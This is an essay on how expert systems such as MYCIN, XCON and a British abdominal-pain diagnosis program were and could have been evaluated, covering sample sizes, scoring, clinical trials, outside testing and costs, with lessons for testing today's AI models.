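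The next decision is which cases to use. O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures like "90% correct" meaningless on their own, because they depend on the mix of cases. Their example is a program that predicts bankruptcy. If 40 of 1,000 firms will fail within the year, a program that predicts no failures is right 96% of the time. A second program that correctly predicts 10 of the 40 failures, but also predicts failure for 20 sound firms, is right only 95% of the time, even though it is the only one of the two that could warn a bank about a failing firm.

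Testers can avoid choosing a flattering mix of cases by taking every case that arrives during a set period, or a random sample of them. If the PROSPECTOR team had mapped the next twenty prospects a mining company looked at, readers would have seen how much barren ground the program also coloured red. But ordinary cases include few rare ones, which is why Yu and colleagues chose hard meningitis cases for MYCIN. A tester can use both kinds of case and report the results separately.

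AI benchmarks are rarely a sample of any customer's work. OpenAI's count of the tasks its researchers gave to agents comes closer because it covers work people wanted done, although the researchers chose which tasks to delegate.

O'Keefe and O'Leary also reject two popular shortcuts. One is to have the expert who supplied the knowledge sign a statement that the program performs at that expert's level. The other is to make the program sit a professional exam. They object that these exams test breadth, while expert systems were narrow, and that the exams set a minimum for entry to a profession rather than measure expertise. The first objection does not apply to language models, which are broad, but the second still applies to a claim based on the bar exam.

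### A test plan for a program like MYCIN

Suppose a team in the late 1970s wants to claim that the drugs its meningitis program recommends miss a treatable organism in fewer than 1% of cases, and that outside specialists accept the program's choices about as often as they accept those of hospital specialists. The team also wants to know what the program does with patients who do not have meningitis.

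The claim about missed organisms needs the most cases. If the program fails in a share p of all cases, the chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If a system passes every test case, the team can rule out any failure rate that would make such a result less than 5% likely. For ten cases without a failure, such as MYCIN's, the team can rule out failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The table lists the number of cases needed for stricter limits.

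| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if two fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

The right-hand column is useful because a test can be wrong in two ways. O'Keefe and O'Leary call the chance of accepting a bad program the user's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the builder's risk. Suppose a program has a true failure rate of only 0.2%, five times better than the team needs. The 299-case test would still reject it about 45% of the time, because that test allows no failures. If the team runs 628 cases and allows two failures, the test rejects the same program only about 13% of the time. The extra 329 cases reduce the builder's risk without raising the user's risk, because a program with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing either test.

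An expert panel could not mark 299 cases the way the 1979 panel marked ten, because ten prescriptions per case and eight evaluators would require nearly 24,000 ratings. But for this claim, the team can use the laboratory's result to check whether the drugs would have treated the organism that eventually grew. The MYCIN team had good reasons not to define correct advice by that organism, but this is a reasonable safety check, and a clerk with a reference table could do most of it. The claim would then cover only patients whose organism the laboratory identified.

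The comparison with specialists does need a panel, but a smaller design would do. The team could take 90 of the same cases and collect three prescriptions for each, from the program, the treating doctor and a hospital specialist. If three outside evaluators mark each prescription without knowing who wrote it, the total is

90 × 3 × 3 = 810 ratings

which is almost the same as the 800 in the 1979 study, but covers nine times as many patients. The drawback is that a majority of three is a less reliable verdict on any one prescription than a majority of eight.

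The team also has to decide what result would count as "about as often". O'Keefe and O'Leary show how easily this goes wrong with an example in which a program and an expert each rate ten cases on a scale from −5 to +5. The program's ratings average 0.51 lower than the expert's, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +0.1. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant by the standard test, and the program passes. They warn that conclusions from so few cases need care.

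A builder can pass this test by running fewer cases. With 40 cases and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −0.8 to −0.2, and the program would fail. A better rule is to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, say one point, and require the whole interval to lie within that limit. Under this rule, the program fails with ten cases, because they leave too much uncertainty, and passes with 40.

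By the same reasoning, if the meningitis program and the specialists both won majority approval in 60% of the 90 cases, the team could say that the program was probably no more than about 12 percentage points worse than the specialists. The ten cases of 1979 could not have supported even this modest claim.

The last set consists of cases outside the program's scope. It might include patients whose fever and stiff neck come from bleeding around the brain, infections with organisms missing from the knowledge base, and infections in parts of the body the program does not cover. Somebody other than the builders should choose them, since the builders will mostly think of exceptions they have already handled. About 60 cases would be enough to rule out a 5% rate of unwarranted answers, if the program declined them all.

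The scoring has to make declining worthwhile. An ordinary percentage of correct answers treats "I don't know" and a dangerous mistake alike, so guessing can only raise a program's score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining earns 1 point on a case outside the program's scope and 0 on a case within it. Within the scope, answering raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be right. The results below are invented.

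| Program | 100 cases within scope | 50 cases outside scope | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 90 right, 10 wrong | 50 answered | −150 |
| Declines when unsure | 80 right, 5 wrong, 15 declined | 45 declined, 5 answered | 85 |
| Declines everything | 100 declined | 50 declined | 50 |

A conventional test would have used only the cases within the scope and ranked the first program highest. The combined score also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of cases outside the scope. With 200 such cases and the same rates, the program that declines everything would win 200 points to 160. The team should therefore publish the results for the two sets separately and let doctors choose the penalty before the test.

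The whole plan needs about 360 cases, which would take 180 hours to type in if each took half an hour. That number was feasible, since the MYCIN team reported running several hundred cases besides the published ones. But a team that corrects the rules as it goes cannot count those cases as a test. It has to stop changing the program, settle how cases will be scored, and then publish every result.

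Altered test questions can reveal brittleness in language models, but these tests seldom reward a model for saying it cannot answer.

### A trial with ordinary doctors

A plan like this covers only the program's advice. To find out whether the advice helps, doctors have to use the program on their own patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports such a trial of the Leeds program in eight British hospitals, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. (Wyatt probably described the same trial, but gave the number of hospitals as 12.) The program applied Bayes' theorem to compare each patient with records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. It used no hand-written rules, but a rule-based program would have needed the same kind of trial.

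The hospitals recorded how well doctors did for about a year without the program and then for two years with it. Adams and colleagues compared the first diagnosis, usually made by a very junior doctor, with the diagnosis at discharge.

| Result | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
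| Appendix already burst at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that delayed urgent surgery by a day or otherwise risked the patient's life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (p = 0.34), although Adams and colleagues listed it among the improvements in their summary. The other changes are too large to be easily explained by chance. Patients of the same doctor are not independent, and each doctor saw about 50 in the test period. If the correlation between two such patients was 0.05, the period's 12,662 patients carry as much information as about 3,700 independent ones, which is still a large sample.

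Part of the gain in first diagnoses came from the scoring. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, although a junior doctor who writes nothing and calls a senior colleague may be doing the right thing. The share of patients without a diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients who did get one, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a real improvement of 14 points but smaller than the headline figure of almost 20.

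The best feature of the trial was that it separated the computer's effect from the effects of the form and feedback that came with it. In four hospitals, some doctors used only a structured form that listed what to ask and examine. Others also had the computer, feedback on their own results, or both. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, to 64.8% with the form and computer, and to at least 68% in every hospital when feedback was added as well. So 11 of the 19 percentage points gained with the form and computer came with the form alone, but in a simple before-and-after comparison all 19 would have been attributed to the computer.

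The trial also showed how much help the program needed and whether busy users had time for it, which no test on prepared cases could have shown. Where the hospitals encouraged doctors to use the computer, the doctors ran it themselves for 44.5% of patients, and research assistants ran it for another 29.6%. In a survey afterwards, 30% of the users who replied said it took too much time when they were busy.

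The design had weaknesses. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, and doctors may work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Adams and colleagues argued that staggering the start in four of the hospitals corrected for this. In a statistical note, they reasonably defended not assigning patients at random because the trial was trying to change doctors, but they could have assigned doctors or whole hospitals at random. Another weakness was that the group at Leeds that had developed the program also analysed the data.

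In AI, the Oxford trial of medical advice and METR's trials with programmers follow the same approach, and both assigned people or tasks at random. Such trials are still much rarer than benchmark scores, and they can take so long that developers replace the models before the results appear.

### What outsiders found

Three years after the British trial was published, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reported weaker results from an independent test of a program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62%, while the clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

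In the British trial, the computer's first choice was right in 68% of the cases where doctors used it. The doctors had left out patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, which should have made the computer's task harder, so the choice of cases does not explain its better result there. But the doctors used for comparison were very different. Those in the British trial were junior doctors who were right less than half the time at the start, and a program can help them without matching clinicians who are right in 65% of cases.

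Sutton's conclusion also goes further than accuracy figures allow, because a less accurate adviser can still be useful if it is right when the doctor is wrong. In a review from the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), Sutton accepted that patients did better after the system arrived, but credited much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback. The British trial's figures support that, though about eight points of the improvement are still attributable to the computer.

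The program did not stay popular for long. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, looked at seven health districts in north-west England that introduced such a system in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it routinely. Seven districts are too few for a national estimate, but the result is a warning that a program can fall out of use once an enthusiastic project team stops looking after it.

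The value of outside testers was already known in the early 1980s, and critics had urged the MYCIN team to test the program outside Stanford. An outside test of a commercial system could have begun as soon as the vendor had a working example to sell. The vendor would have had to give up some control, and the testers would have had to spend a lot of time. The MYCIN team's second panel had been very slow to reply, but in the meningitis study the team cut the delay by more than half by asking fewer questions and using a checklist.

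Outsiders should still judge the advice without knowing its source, as in the meningitis study. Their independence also depends on who controls the results. METR, for example, could not publish everything it saw at Anthropic. Anyone can test a product on public sale, as the testers of Workado's detector did, but outsiders who want to test a model that a company uses only internally have to accept the company's terms.

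### Counting projects and costs

A buyer could not have learned how often projects failed from tests of individual systems, however good the tests were. Someone had to record every project when it began and check on it years later, because a register of only finished systems omits the failures. The evidence that this practice was common knowledge is weaker than for any other in this section. The MYCIN team's nine stages follow a single system, and O'Keefe and O'Leary do not propose a register either, though they complain that few accounts of testing efforts had been published.

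A register started in 1980 could have given the "Dark Ages" panel of 1984 better evidence than hearsay. Companies would have resisted it because their best systems were secret and their failures were embarrassing. But shell vendors could simply have telephoned 100 randomly chosen customers a year after the sale and asked whether anybody was using a system built with the product.

Judging by the figures in Harmon's newsletter, at most about one copy of VP-Expert in twelve led to a working system. If someone had telephoned 100 customers and eight had reported a working system, the 95% interval for the success rate would have run from about 4% to 15%. These calls would have taken a few days and shown that sales counts greatly exaggerated success. They would not have shown why the other customers stopped, or whether those customers had ever intended to build anything.

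AI companies could do the same with less effort, since they can see which business accounts remain active, although an active account does not prove that the work is any good. A company that buys AI can also keep a private register of its pilots, recording each one's purpose and the date of its next check at the start.

Full lifetime cost was a more familiar idea. The MYCIN team listed cost-effectiveness among the things to evaluate and wanted firm maintenance plans before general release, but noted that few AI systems had reached that stage. Bobrow and colleagues recommended making a maintenance plan once friendly users had tried the prototype, so that managers could compare the whole project's cost with its value.

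A team at Xerox spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a disk unit. Repairs to the unit were taking up 30 to 50% of the repair group's resources, so the program looked valuable. The project then paused for three months. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board, which a technician could swap. The program's knowledge was obsolete before anybody had used it. An estimate of lifetime cost should therefore include a guess at how long the knowledge will stay useful. DEC could have made a better guess about XCON from the many problem reports in its first year.

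The abdominal-pain program shows that even a favourable estimate can mislead. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over two years, or about £13,000 a year for each hospital. In the first year, a hospital spent at most about £6,000 on the computer, its upkeep and a part-time assistant. On these figures the system paid for itself within months, but most of the districts in north-west England gave it up.

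One possible reason is that the hospital gained from shorter stays and fewer operations, while a busy junior doctor had to fill in the form. Adams and colleagues also warned that resources a hospital frees may lie idle. An empty bed saves little money if the hospital still staffs the ward. The full cost of an AI tool today likewise includes the time people spend checking its results and the repeated testing each new version requires, and the person who does the checking may not be the one who benefits.

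### Would strict tests have stopped XCON?

Demanding tests can also end a program that would have become useful. DEC nearly cancelled XCON three times, and the program later saved the company millions of dollars a year. On a strict reading of its 1979 test, XCON got 76% of orders right at the first attempt. At that rate, it had about a 6% chance of getting ten orders in a row right, let alone the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A manager who had insisted on that standard would have ended the project in its first year.

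The MYCIN team argued that a test should fit the stage of development. A prototype needs to handle only a few cases, because its purpose is to show that the approach could work. If a more mature program fails its formal test, the builders go back to refining it. The failure counts against the claim of expert performance, but it is not by itself a reason to cancel the project.

The required level should also depend on the damage a mistake can do. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought DEC could accept a high user's risk with XCON because the people who previously did the job were unreliable, whereas for a medical program that risk must be close to zero.

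The threat to XCON came from inflated expectations, so its history gives little reason to fear honest testing. A written statement that XCON would get about three-quarters of orders right in its first year, with a person checking each one, would have lowered those expectations. But it might also have made the program harder to sell to managers, and the project's supporters may have known that.

Matching tests to stages leaves a loophole, because a team can stay at the refinement stage for years and keep asking for patience. The MYCIN team wanted builders to state at the outset how they would judge success or failure. This helps if they also set a date. In his first plan for Cyc, Lenat did both by naming a result that would make him reconsider the project within a few years.

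The order of the stages is also open to question. The MYCIN team wanted to establish that the advice was good before testing the program with users, so that if users then rejected it, the fault had to lie elsewhere. This order makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but it can delay important discoveries that take little effort to make. A few days on a hospital ward in the mid-1970s might have shown that doctors would not answer 50 or 60 questions at a keyboard, years before specialists marked the meningitis cases. DEC might likewise have learned earlier that its factories could not use XCON's plans for incomplete orders. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor learned late in the project that the expert behind their first knowledge base worked very differently from other experts. An informal trial with a few users and a second expert takes little effort, and builders can run one well before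 the program is ready for a formal test.

Today's systems also change faster than a long trial can follow. The British hospitals spent about three years collecting data, and a company using a language model may change versions several times in that period. The MYCIN team recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, to check that a correction had not broken something that used to work. A company can do this in an afternoon, with a few hundred examples of its own work, each time its supplier releases a new model. It should keep the examples private to avoid contamination. It can save the slower trials with staff for changes large enough to alter how people use the system.
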